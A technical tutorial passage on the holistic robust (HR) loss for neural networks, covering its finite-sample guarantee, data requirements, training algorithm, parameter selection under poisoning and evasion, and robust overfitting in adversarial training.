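The bound need not hold for all models at once. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) show this in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* for data spread uniformly between $-1$ and 1. For any radius $r$, they construct a continuous loss with a single parameter such that, with probability 1, some parameter value breaks the bound. Their proof generalises the fact that the numbers $\sin 1,\sin 2,\sin 3,\dots$ come arbitrarily close to every value between $-1$ and 1.

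In a simplified version, the loss is $1+\sin(\omega z)$, where $\omega$ is the parameter. Its true average is 1 for every $\omega$, but for almost every sample, some very large $\omega$ brings the loss close to zero at all the training points at once. With $r=0.1$, the KL ball allows 9.5% of the mass to move to a point where the loss is 2, so the worst-case average is only about 0.19, roughly a fifth of the true average. Limiting the number of parameters would not have prevented this, since there is only one.

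Allowing each point to move slightly does prevent it. The distance between a low point and a high point of this loss is $\pi/\omega$. If $\mathcal N$ allows changes of up to 0.1 and $\omega$ is above about 31, every training point near a low point can move to a high point. The inflated loss at each of these training points is then 2, and so is the HR loss. In general, a model that does well only at the exact training points has a high inflated loss.

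### Where the covering number comes from

The HR loss therefore combines the KL ball with small movements of the data. The proof of Theorem C.4 bounds the chance that this smoothed ball misses $D$:

1. Call an empirical distribution bad if nothing within LP distance $\delta$ of it has a KL divergence of at most $r$ from $D$.
2. Cover the bad distributions with LP balls of radius $\delta$ centred on bad distributions. The proof uses at most $(4/\delta)^m$ of them. A finite number is enough because two distributions are close in the LP sense if they put nearly the same share of their mass in each small region of the data space.
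3. Every distribution in one of these balls has a KL divergence above $r$ from $D$, since otherwise its centre would not be bad. The balls are also convex, and the chance that a sample lands in a convex set of this kind is at most $e^{-rn}$.
4. Multiply the number of balls by $e^{-rn}$ to bound the chance of a bad sample.

If the clean sample is not bad, the path from the poisoned training data to the test data exists, and the HR loss covers it. None of the four steps involves $\theta$, so the guarantee holds for every model at once and the number of weights does not appear in it.

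Conventional bounds on test loss depend on the complexity of the set of models, for example through its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many points the models can label in every possible way. Bennouna and colleagues consider it critical for neural networks that their bound has no such term, because these networks usually have far more weights than training points. The drawback is that their bound depends on the size of the data space instead.

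### How much data the bound needs

Suppose the data are points in $[0,1]^d$, distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and $\delta=0.1$ and $r=0.1$. Covering the space takes $5^d$ balls, and the bound on the failure probability drops below 1 once $n$ exceeds $5^d\log(40)/0.1$. The figures below were calculated from the formula and do not appear in the papers.

| Dimension $d$ | Balls needed | Data points before the guarantee says anything |
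|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 184 |
| 2 | 25 | about 922 |
| 3 | 125 | about 4,600 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | about 360 million |

Once the bound on the failure probability falls below 100%, thirty more data points are enough to reduce it to 5% in any of these cases. For a problem with one or two measurements, an ordinary data set is large enough to obtain the guarantee.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and $5^{3072}$ has 2,148 digits. Photographs occupy only a small part of this space, and covering that part would be enough for the sampling step. But even if photographs formed a set as simple as a ten-dimensional cube, the formula would still require hundreds of millions of images.

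Changing $r$ or $\delta$ does not solve the problem. With $r=1$, the ten-dimensional case needs 36 million points instead of 360 million, but the KL step alone can then move 63% of the mass to the worst point. With $\delta=0.5$, one ball covers the whole cube in any dimension and 21 points are enough, but $\alpha$ must then be at least 0.5, and with $r=0.1$ the HR loss is always at least 71% of the largest possible loss.

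The guarantee may need somewhat more data than the table suggests. Step 2 needs balls centred on bad distributions, and covering part of a space with balls centred in that part can take more balls than covering the whole space. A single disc of radius 1 covers itself, but covering its rim with discs of radius 1 centred on the rim takes three. The published proof does not account for this. Halving the radius fixes the problem and gives the failure bound $(8/\delta)^{m'}e^{-rn}$, where $m'$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta/2$ needed to cover the data space. Liu and colleagues state their own bound in this form. With the same settings, the corrected bound requires about 438 points in one dimension, 4,400 in two and 440 billion in ten.

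### Is the need for so much data real?

A vacuous bound does not show that the HR loss fails, because the proof might be loose. But a direct check suggests that much of the problem is real.

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, every distribution in the LP ball has at least 95% of its mass within $\mathcal N$ of a training point, and the KL step can reduce this share to as little as 79.4%. The ambiguity set can therefore contain the clean distribution only if at least 79.4% of new clean data points lie within $\mathcal N$ of a training point. If $\mathcal N$ does not change labels, the training point must also have the same label.

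For uniform data in ten dimensions, the required share is 71.8% with the smallest settings that a margin of 0.1 allows, $\alpha=0.1$ and a radius of 0.1 for $\mathcal N$. Each training point accounts for at most $0.2^{10}$ of the volume, or about one ten-millionth, so reaching that share takes at least 7 million training points. The figure of 360 million is pessimistic, but no proof could reduce it to a few thousand.

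Developers can run the same check on their own data by measuring how many held-out points lie within $\mathcal N$ of a training point. With $\epsilon=8/255$, new photographs rarely lie that close. A network could have zero loss within $\mathcal N$ of each training image and the maximum loss $M$ everywhere else. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, its HR loss would be $0.206M$, while its test loss on new photographs would be close to $M$. If the set of possible models includes such a network, the claim about all models at once is false for that data set. This does not contradict Theorem C.4, because $n$ is far too small for the theorem to guarantee anything.

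A trained network normally does much better on new images than in this extreme example. Its HR loss may well exceed its test loss, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The margins, and the case of no poisoning

The margin $\delta$ makes the HR loss more pessimistic even if nobody attacks. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 8 brightness steps out of 255. With $\delta=0.1$, $\mathcal N$ has to allow 33.5 steps, and $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.1 even if every label is right. At $r=0.1$, the HR loss is then at least 28% of the largest possible loss, however well the model fits the data. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.01 makes these additions much smaller, but raises the number of points required in two dimensions from 922 to about 150,000.

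Neither theorem covers $\alpha=0$. The finite-sample theorem requires $\alpha\ge\delta>0$, and Theorem 4.1 requires the poisoned fraction of the data to be less than $\alpha$, which is impossible when $\alpha=0$. Both theorems therefore exclude adversarial training with only a KL term added. They also exclude $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, because the blurring requires $\mathcal N$ to contain nonzero values.

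The case $\alpha=0$ looks repairable if $\mathcal N$ keeps its margin. One can divide the data space into $k$ cells, none wider than $\delta$, and redistribute the sample's mass within each cell in proportion to $D$. No mass moves further than $\delta$, so this uses none of the corruption fraction. The remaining divergence depends only on how much mass each cell holds, and the finite version of Sanov's theorem bounds the failure probability by $(n+1)^ke^{-rn}$. This is a sketch, not one of the published theorems. In one dimension, with ten cells and $r=0.1$, the bound falls below 1 at about 650 points, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

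The margin also applies to labels. This makes no difference for a classifier, because the labels are separate categories and a small enough $\delta$ cannot turn one into another. In the earlier regression example, however, $\mathcal N$ included no variation in the responses $y_i$. To use the theorem, developers have to let each response vary by $\delta$, which adds $\delta$ to every absolute error.

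### Why no smaller loss has the same guarantee

Theorem 3.2 of the 2022 paper and Theorem C.5 of the 2023 paper show that the HR loss is no larger than its guarantee requires. This matters because any sufficiently large number would also be an upper bound. Suppose that another loss depends on the training data only through the empirical distribution and that, for every clean distribution and every attack within the limits, the probability that it underestimates the test loss of some model falls at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to first order in the exponent. Then it is at least as high as the HR loss for every model and every data set. The theorems assume that $\alpha$ and $r$ are positive, that the loss is bounded and continuous in the data, and that $\mathcal N$ has an interior around zero and is the closure of that interior.

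The proof takes the worst-case distribution as the true one. In the example with ten training points, the HR loss was 0.81 for $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0.05$. Suppose a rival loss gives 0.75 for the same model and data. If the true distribution has the worst-case weights from that example, with 21.1% on the point with the largest possible loss, then the test loss is 0.81 once the attacker perturbs the test points, which is higher than the rival's 0.75.

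Occasionally, a large sample from this distribution will contain exactly 10% of each of its ten points. The divergence is 0.05, so the probability of this is roughly $e^{-0.05n}$. The attacker then replaces the 10% at the worst point with copies of the one missing training point. The developers see their ten original points in equal proportions and calculate 0.75, although the test loss is 0.81. Because the rival's estimate is too low by 0.06, the attack still works with slightly smaller values of $\alpha$ and $r$. The probability of underestimation therefore falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$, so the rival does not have the guarantee.

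This makes the HR loss the best choice for a demanding requirement, but the requirement may be stricter than developers need. They may know something about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance, and could use it to get a lower loss. They may also want the guarantee to hold with a fixed 95% probability instead of one that keeps rising with $n$. As Liu and colleagues point out, the KL radius can then shrink in proportion to $1/n$. In the two-dimensional case above, $r$ would fall from 0.1 to about 0.0095 for 10,000 points.

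### What "certified" means

The certificate in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* is an upper bound on the average test loss. Its failure probability refers to the draw of the training set, not to the share of test images the model gets wrong. A failure probability of 5% means that at most 5% of training sets would give a bound that is too low for some model.

With cross-entropy, we can use the bound on test loss to limit the error rate. If a classifier gets an image wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. If the average test loss is at most 0.3, the classifier therefore gets at most $0.3/0.693$, or about 43%, of the perturbed test images wrong. A loss bound of 0.693 or more doesn't limit the error rate.

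Other work on robustness uses "certificate" for a guarantee about a single prediction. For example, it might guarantee that no change of up to 8 steps per pixel can alter the trained network's "panda" label for a particular photograph. This guarantee needs no assumption about where the photograph came from, and it can hold even if the photograph shows a dog. The HR certificate concerns correct answers on future data, but only on average, so it cannot be used to decide whether to trust the network on one photograph.

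The guarantee also applies only to the exact HR loss. When developers train a neural network, they usually have to estimate the inflated losses and the largest possible loss with lower bounds, and the guarantee does not cover the loss computed from those estimates.

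## Training a neural network and setting the three parameters

Nobody can compute the exact HR loss of a large neural network, so developers train with an estimate. Bennouna and colleagues get this estimate by modifying adversarial training, which processes the data in small random groups of perhaps 128 images, called minibatches. The main change is that the images in a minibatch no longer count equally.

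### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 of the 2023 paper repeats the following steps.

1. Take a minibatch of training images.
2. Run a PGD attack on each image. The loss on the perturbed image $z'_i$ is the estimate of its inflated loss.
3. Use the highest of these losses as the estimate of the largest possible loss $M$.
4. Solve the finite program for the worst-case weights, with the minibatch in place of the full training set. The solution gives a weight $p_i$ for each perturbed image and a weight $p_0$ for the worst point.
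5. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the gradient

$$\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z'_i)+p_0\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,z'_{\max}),$$

where $z'_{\max}$ is the perturbed image with the highest loss in the minibatch.

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same minibatch a chosen number of times, then take the next one. If each minibatch serves twice in a row, training makes half as many passes through the data, so the total number of updates stays the same.

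Adversarial training with PGD is the same procedure with equal weights, so it skips steps 3 and 4.

The perturbations and weights depend on $\theta$, but by Danskin's theorem both can be held constant when computing the gradient, because at a maximum, small permitted changes to them cannot raise the loss to first order. The theorem requires exact maximisers, which PGD cannot guarantee. It also gives a single gradient only if the maximiser is unique. If two images tie for the lowest loss, the program can replace either of them, and each choice produces a different gradient.

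Suppose the ten points from the earlier example form one minibatch, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=0.05$. One of the two easiest points gets no weight. The point with a loss of 1.0 gets about 32% of the weight, half for itself and half because it stands in for the worst possible point. Adversarial training would give it 10%.

The effect is stronger in larger minibatches. With 128 images and $\alpha=0.05$, the hardest image gets at least 5.8% of the weight, compared with 0.8% in adversarial training. If that image is mislabelled, the update pushes the network towards the wrong answer. The exact HR loss gives this extra weight to the worst point in the whole data space, which is usually not a training image.

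### Software

Bennouna and colleagues released a library for PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. Users install it with `pip install HR_Neural_Networks`. Ordinary PyTorch code averages the losses in a minibatch, but the HR calculation uses each loss separately, so the user changes the loss function from `reduction='mean'` to `reduction='none'`. The user then creates an HR object from the network, the batch size, the loss function and the three parameters, and calls its `HR_criterion` function in the training loop. PyTorch can differentiate the result automatically. For other frameworks, the library supplies only the weights.

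The library supports perturbation sets that limit either the Euclidean length of the change or the change to each pixel. Its documentation, *Holistic Robust Neural Networks*, describes the HR training loss as, with high probability, an upper bound on the out-of-sample loss, but this guarantee does not cover the estimate that the training loop computes.

A newer general package, *dro* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, includes the HR loss for both linear models and neural networks. It fits linear models with a convex solver, and the default one needs no commercial licence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *DRO* that, with 10,000 data points, rewriting the constraints in vector form cut the solution time for the HR loss from about 900 seconds to 2.6 seconds. Their perturbation set lets inputs move within a Euclidean ball but keeps labels fixed. The package also works with the parameter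 search tools in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library.

### Running time

Bennouna and colleagues measured the time per epoch (one pass through the training data). MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in more classes.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | PGD | HR |
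|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.04 min | 0.28 min | 1.30 min |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.24 min | 2.60 min | 2.75 min |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3.39 min | 6.06 min | 6.36 min |
| EfficientNet, Tiny ImageNet | 7.65 min | 39.59 min | 40.87 min |

The HR loss adds less than 6% to the time for PGD training in the last three rows, but on MNIST training takes more than four times as long. The paper's abstract calls the extra burden "negligible", which is accurate only for the larger networks. Most of the extra time compared with ordinary training comes from the PGD attack, which makes an epoch on CIFAR-10 about eleven times as long.

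Bennouna and colleagues explain that the conic program depends only on the batch size, so solving it takes no longer for a larger network or larger images. This explains the percentages but not all of the absolute times. The HR loss adds 61 seconds per epoch on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10, although MNIST has only a fifth more training images. The runs probably differed in batch size or some other setting.

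Developers can avoid most of this computation by using the sort and the search for $\eta$, which give the same weights as a general solver. For 128 numbers, these two steps take far less work than a PGD attack.

### Three reasons why the computed loss is too low

First, PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The HR loss never falls when an individual loss rises, so if PGD underestimates the inflated losses, it can make the computed HR loss too low but not too high. How much PGD misses depends partly on its settings. Bennouna and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 0.1 in their experiments with several kinds of corruption, and a step size of 0.2, the default in their attack software. Each step is twice the radius, so the attack only tries points on the surface of the ball.

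Second, the highest loss in the minibatch replaces the largest possible loss, $M$. In the ten-point example, $M$ was 2 and the highest inflated loss was 1.0. Using 1.0 in place of 2 reduces the HR loss from about 0.81 to about 0.61. If $M$ were 10, the exact HR loss would be 2.56 and the estimate would still be 0.61. Larger minibatches help only a little, because their highest loss cannot exceed the highest in the training set.

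The third reason is that the average HR loss over minibatches is at most the HR loss of the full data. For two minibatches of equal size, the average of their worst-case distributions belongs to the ambiguity set of the combined data, because averaging cannot raise the LP cost or the KL divergence above the average of their values for the two minibatches. The HR loss of the combined data is therefore at least the average of the two HR losses. In other words, the HR loss is concave in the data distribution, so Jensen's inequality extends the result to randomly drawn minibatches.

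We can combine the second and third effects by splitting the ten points into the five easiest and the five hardest.

| Calculation | Largest possible loss of 2 | Highest loss in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| All ten points together | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Average over two batches of five | 0.79 | 0.51 |

If PGD also underestimates the loss by 0.05 at every point, the last figure falls to 0.46. The plain average of the inflated losses is 0.42, so little of the intended pessimism is left. This split is extreme, and random batches would usually lose less pessimism.

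In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved the same inequality for several related losses, including CVaR, and showed that the gap shrinks as the batch grows. When they trained linear models on digits and on ImageNet photographs, the gap was already negligible with batches of ten. But the losses they studied only reweight observed points, so their results don't cover the error from estimating $M$. In the example, that error is by far the larger of the two.

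Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove nearly all of the minibatch error. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one, and it compares each large batch with its own halves to estimate the average error of the small ones. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning* (2020) reports needing much less computation than earlier methods. However, Levy and colleagues found that the technique made the gradients noisier, and that plain minibatches of a well-chosen size did better in practice. Opinions still differ on how serious the error is. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) counts biased minibatch gradients as a practical drawback of an earlier DRO method.

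Developers who want to quote the HR loss as a bound should recompute it after training. With the network fixed, they can run a stronger attack on every training image, set $M$ to the cap on the loss, and do the sort and search once for the whole data set. This removes the other two errors, but the result can still be too low if the attack misses a more damaging perturbation. The bound may also be too high to be useful. With a cap of 9.2, $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, the HR loss is at least 1.9 for any network, while a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

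### Choosing the perturbation set

$\mathcal N$ should come from knowledge of the application, such as the measured error of a sensor or the largest edit an attacker could make unnoticed, because an attacker's later actions cannot be predicted from training data alone.

The same $\epsilon$ can allow attacks of very different sizes, depending on how it is measured. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean radius of 0.1, spread evenly over them, changes each by less than half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. Changing every number by 8 steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, 17 times as much. Bennouna and colleagues used the 8-step limit when they studied robust overfitting, but only the radius of 0.1 when they combined evasion with poisoning and small samples. They explain that a larger attack caused "catastrophic overfitting" in that setting. A network trained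 with the smaller radius has not been shown to withstand the larger attack.

Rescaling the inputs also changes the meaning of $\epsilon$. Many training programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, a limit of $8/255\approx0.031$ on the original scale becomes about 0.125 on the new one. Keeping $\epsilon=8/255$ after rescaling would protect only against perturbations a quarter of the intended size.

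### Choosing the corruption fraction

An audit of the labels gives a starting value for $\alpha$. In the earlier example, the audit found 10 errors among 200 labels, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. If the developers check 2,000 labels and find 100 errors, the estimate is still 5%, but the plausible upper limit falls to about 6%. With a loss cap of 9.2 and $r=0$, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.09 to 0.06 reduces the exact HR loss by up to 0.28, so the larger audit may be worth the effort.

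The audited labels have to be a random sample from the same source as the rest. Auditors also need to look for the kind of corruption they fear, because checking only whether each label fits its picture will miss a faint trigger in a correctly labelled photograph. If an attacker may have access to part of the data, that part's share of the data is a safer value for $\alpha$ than the error rate in an audit.

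### Choosing the KL radius

For data with one or two measurements, the finite-sample guarantee can supply $r$. If $p$ is the acceptable probability of failure, setting the bound equal to $p$ and solving gives

$$r=\frac{m\log(4/\delta)+\log(1/p)}{n}.$$

With one measurement between 0 and 1, $\delta=0.1$, $p=0.05$ and 10,000 data points, $r$ is about 0.0021. The corrected bound gives about 0.0047.

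In ten dimensions the same calculation gives a radius of about 3,600, and at that radius the HR loss equals the largest possible loss. Dropping the term with $m$ would give a small radius but no guarantee. For images, developers in practice choose $r$ by validation.

### Choosing all three by validation

Validation means training models with several settings and comparing them on data not used in training. Bennouna and colleagues trained on 70% of the training data and kept 30% for validation. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for each of $\alpha$, $r$ and $\epsilon$, which makes $4^3=64$ models. The competing methods had at most 12 settings each, which matters for the later comparisons.

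The grid contains ordinary training, adversarial training, KL-DRO and total variation DRO as special cases, so the search can select one of these if it is the best choice for a data set. However, training 64 models on the full CIFAR-10 data could take up to 880 hours. Bennouna and colleagues mostly trained for 300 epochs, which takes about 14 hours per model at 2.75 minutes per epoch. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes automatically, to avoid tuning the learning rate by hand for so many models.

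Developers should compare settings by validation loss or error rate, not by HR training loss. Raising any of the three parameters enlarges the ambiguity set, which can raise a given model's HR loss but cannot lower it. Choosing the setting with the lowest HR training loss would therefore always favour zero for all three.

Picking the best of 64 models also makes the chosen model's validation score look too good. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training data, the validation set has 3,750 images, and an error rate of about one third has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If all 64 models were equally good and their scores varied independently, the chosen one would look about 1.8 points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because the models share validation images. Bennouna and colleagues used a separate test set, which gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's error rate.

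### When the validation data are corrupted

A validation set taken from poisoned training data is also poisoned. The harm depends on the kind of corruption and the measure developers use.

Suppose there are ten classes and 10% of the labels change at random to one of the other nine. A model whose true error rate is $e$ then has an expected measured error rate of $0.1+0.889e$. A true rate of 25% gives an expected measured rate of about 32%, but ranking models by expected measured error still gives the same order as ranking them by true error.

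Wrong labels in the validation data can reverse the ranking of two models by cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten classes and both models always give the correct class the highest probability. Model A gives it 0.991 and each other class 0.001, while model B gives it 0.91 and each other class 0.01. On clean labels, A has a loss of 0.009 and B has 0.094. With 10% random wrong labels, A's loss rises to 0.70 and B's only to 0.55, because A has a higher loss on each wrong label. Selecting by validation loss would then favour B, and more generally settings that make the network less confident.

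Systematic corruption is worse because it can reverse the ranking by error rate too. If annotators label most red pandas as foxes, the validation set contains the same mistake, and a model that copies it scores better than one that labels them correctly. A backdoor trigger that appears in both the training and validation data has the same effect. Checking the validation set by hand fixes this. Even 1,000 checked images help, although an error rate of 25% then has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

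Validation error can also leave out the effects of evasion and sampling error. Held-out training images have not been altered by the test-time attack, so developers have to run the attack on them separately for each candidate model. Without it, $\epsilon=0$ will often look best. If neighbouring frames of one video fall on both sides of the split, the validation images are almost copies of training images and a small $r$ looks sufficient, so all frames of a video should go to the same side.

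### Signs of a badly chosen value

| Parameter | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | Good results on clean images, but a sharp rise in errors under the expected attack | High error on clean images, and a training loss that stays near that of random guessing |
| $\alpha$ | The network reproduces labels known to be wrong, or its test loss exceeds its HR training loss | Easy images get no weight, and errors on them increase |
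| $r$ | Validation loss is far above training loss, and results vary widely between random subsamples | Training and validation losses are close together but both high |

Bennouna and colleagues saw some of these signs in their experiments. When they trained on random subsamples of CIFAR-10, raising $r$ reduced the average test loss and its variation between subsamples, and the benefit was greatest with the least data. When they flipped labels, the HR training loss exceeded the test loss once $\alpha$ was roughly as large as the share of flipped labels. Setting $\alpha$ much higher made the models too conservative and worsened their results.

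Training accuracy is another quick check on $\alpha$. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the network agrees with 97% of all the labels, it must reproduce wrong labels on at least 7% of the images.

Developers can also monitor the effective number of images in a minibatch. To compute it, they add $p_0$ to the hardest image's weight from step 4, then divide one by the sum of the squared weights. The result is about 6.2 for the ten-point minibatch. If it drops to a handful in a minibatch of 128, a few images determine each update, and $\alpha$ or $r$ is probably too high.

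When a network does badly, the following checks help to find the cause.

1. Train once with all three parameters at zero. If the network cannot fit even the training data, look first at the learning rate or the architecture.
2. Take the network that did badly and measure its average loss on training images and on hand-checked validation images, each with and without an attack. Use the attack from the threat model, even if training used a smaller $\epsilon$.
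3. If the training losses are already high, lower the parameters one at a time, starting with the largest relative to the threat model.
4. If the training losses are low but the attack raises the validation loss sharply, compare the effect of the attack on the two sets. A large rise on both suggests that $\epsilon$ is too low. A large rise on the validation images alone suggests that $r$ is too low.
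5. If the validation loss is high even without an attack, check whether the network reproduces known wrong labels. If it does, raise $\alpha$; otherwise try a higher $r$.
6. Retrain with several random seeds after each change. Since $\alpha$ and $r$ reinforce each other, try lowering one after raising the other.

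## Overfitting in adversarial training and the effect of the KL term

Robust overfitting is the rise in test loss during prolonged adversarial training. It is mostly absent from the ordinary training of large networks. Bennouna and Van Parys use the KL term to counter it, and the main alternative is to stop training earlier.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under a PGD attack, fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 but rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the error on unaltered test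 images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so checking only those images would not have revealed the overfitting.

The same overfitting occurred on other data sets. When Rice and colleagues continued to train a public ImageNet network, its robust error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that overfitting is much weaker with attacks of size 2/255 than with attacks of size 8/255.

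Robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack that training used. It differs from the "catastrophic overfitting" mentioned earlier, in which a network learns to resist only a weak attack, so a stronger attack on the training images exposes the problem.

Rice and colleagues tested whether the training schedule and the size of the network caused the overfitting. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the error curves smoother, but they still rose, and the lowest error was higher than before. Doubling the width of the network reduced the lowest error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, still a gap of seven points.

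Early stopping worked better. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured the robust error on them during training, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. With a smaller network, the pre-activation ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the version by its error on the test set would have given 46.7%. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping. Combined with early stopping, it reached 40.2%.

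Researchers still disagree about what causes overfitting in adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two main suspected causes, sharp loss landscapes (in which a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot) and memorisation of certain training images. It describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. However, fitting the training data perfectly is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can reach almost zero adversarial training loss and still have a low robust test error if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations.

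### Splitting the gap in two

Theorem 3.2 of the 2023 paper splits the gap between the test and training loss of adversarial training into two parts. Its proof extends the earlier argument with two data sets, A and B, drawn independently from $D$.

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the models that adversarial training produces from A and B. Let $B[\theta]$ be data set B after an attacker has perturbed every point within $\mathcal N$ to do the most damage to model $\theta$, and let $L(\theta;S)$ be the average loss of $\theta$ on data $S$. The expected gap is

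$$G_{\text{AT}}=\mathbb E\big[L(\theta_A;B[\theta_A])-L(\theta_B;B[\theta_B])\big].$$

The first term is the test loss of $\theta_A$, because training on A made no use of B. The second is the training loss of $\theta_B$, which on average equals that of $\theta_A$. Adding and subtracting $L(\theta_A;B[\theta_B])$ gives

$$G_{\text{AT}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[L(\theta_A;B[\theta_B])-L(\theta_B;B[\theta_B])\big]}_{\text{ordinary gap on adversarial data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[L(\theta_A;B[\theta_A])-L(\theta_A;B[\theta_B])\big]}_{\text{change of adversary}}.$$

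The ordinary gap compares the two models on the same perturbed images, which the attacker designed to fool $\theta_B$. Only $\theta_B$ trained on these images, so the gap is the usual disadvantage of a model tested on new data.

The other term is the extra loss when the attacker redesigns the perturbations to fool $\theta_A$. It cannot be negative, because $B[\theta_A]$ is by definition the most damaging version of B for $\theta_A$. Bennouna and colleagues interpret it as measuring how closely the model has adapted to the perturbations used in training.

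Suppose, for example, that a measurement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each data set contains one measurement, and an attacker can shift any measurement by up to 0.1. The model is a single number and the loss is squared error. Adversarial training sets this number equal to the measurement in the data set, so the training loss is $0.1^2=0.01$. A new measurement matches it half the time, which gives the same loss, and differs half the time, which gives a loss of $1.1^2=1.21$. The average test loss is therefore 0.61, which is 0.60 higher than the training loss.

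Shifting the measurement in B up or down is equally bad for $\theta_B$, so suppose the attacker targeting $\theta_B$ does each half the time. If A and B differ, the loss of $\theta_A$ on this perturbed version of B is the average of $1.1^2$ and $0.9^2$, or 1.01. Averaging over the cases where A and B agree or differ gives 0.51, and subtracting the training loss of 0.01 leaves an ordinary gap of 0.50. An attacker who knows $\theta_A$ would always shift the measurement away from $\theta_A$. This raises the loss from 1.01 to 1.21 when A and B differ, which happens half the time, so the change of adversary adds 0.10 on average.

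### The saddle-point assumption

The theorem assumes that the trained model and its attacker form a saddle point, meaning that neither could do better while the other stayed fixed. This holds for the attacker by definition, but it is a restrictive assumption about the model. It requires that if we froze the perturbed training images at the end of adversarial training, no other model could have a lower average loss on them.

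This assumption makes $\theta_B$ the model that ordinary training would choose for $B[\theta_B]$, so the first term is an ordinary gap. Without the assumption, the split is still correct and the change of adversary is still non-negative, but the first term could be negative. The total gap still cannot be negative, because adversarial training is ordinary training with the inflated loss, and the earlier two-data-set argument applies directly.

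When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression, a minimax theorem provides the saddle point. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, though Bennouna and colleagues cite 2021 work by Gidel and colleagues suggesting that the assumption may hold approximately for them. But a large network can often memorise a fixed set of images, so ordinary training on the frozen images might well find a lower loss. The difference can be no larger than the adversarial training loss, because cross-entropy is never negative. The assumption is therefore nearly true for a network that fits its perturbed training images almost perfectly, and doubtful for one that does not.

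### No comparison with training on clean data

Bennouna and colleagues write that their result shows that adversarial training generalises worse than ordinary training. The theorem supports this only if the ordinary training uses the adversarially perturbed data. It does not compare the generalisation gap of adversarial training with that of ordinary training on clean data, which could be larger or smaller.

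In the example with one measurement, the clean gap is 0.50 and the adversarial gap is 0.60, but the adversarial gap can also be smaller than the clean one. Suppose the model predicts $\theta x$, the input $x$ is always 1, and the response is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each data set again contains one point, and the loss is squared error. Ordinary training fits its one point exactly, so the training loss is 0, the average test loss is 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. Now suppose an attacker can change $x$ by up to 2. Any $\theta$ other than zero makes the worst case worse, so adversarial training always chooses $\theta=0$. The training and test losses then both average 2.5, and the gap is zero because the model predicts 0 whatever the training data.

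The evidence that the gap is larger than on clean data comes from other work, including experiments by Rice and colleagues. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also cites several proofs that learning to resist attacks can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple data.

The theorem also does not explain why the robust error starts to rise partway through training. It applies only to the model with the lowest adversarial training loss, not to the models that training produces before reaching it. The gap can be large while the test loss is still falling.

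### How the KL radius changes the weights

In the experiments on robust overfitting, Bennouna and colleagues set $\alpha=0$ and $r>0$. Each perturbed image again has a weight proportional to $1/(\eta-\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is its inflated loss.

The next table shows some of the weights for the minibatch of ten from the earlier example, using the highest loss in the batch instead of the largest possible loss. Adversarial training corresponds to $r=0$.

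| Inflated loss | Weight at $r=0$ | Weight at $r=0.1$ | Weight at $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (each of two images) | 10% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 24.0% | 32.8% |

The average loss under these weights rises from 0.42 to 0.56 at $r=0.1$ and 0.62 at $r=0.2$.

The KL term should reduce overfitting for two reasons. First, it reduces how much the network gains from becoming more confident about images it already classifies correctly under attack. Second, for small $r$, it acts like the variance penalty described earlier, which disfavors models whose low training loss may be partly due to luck.

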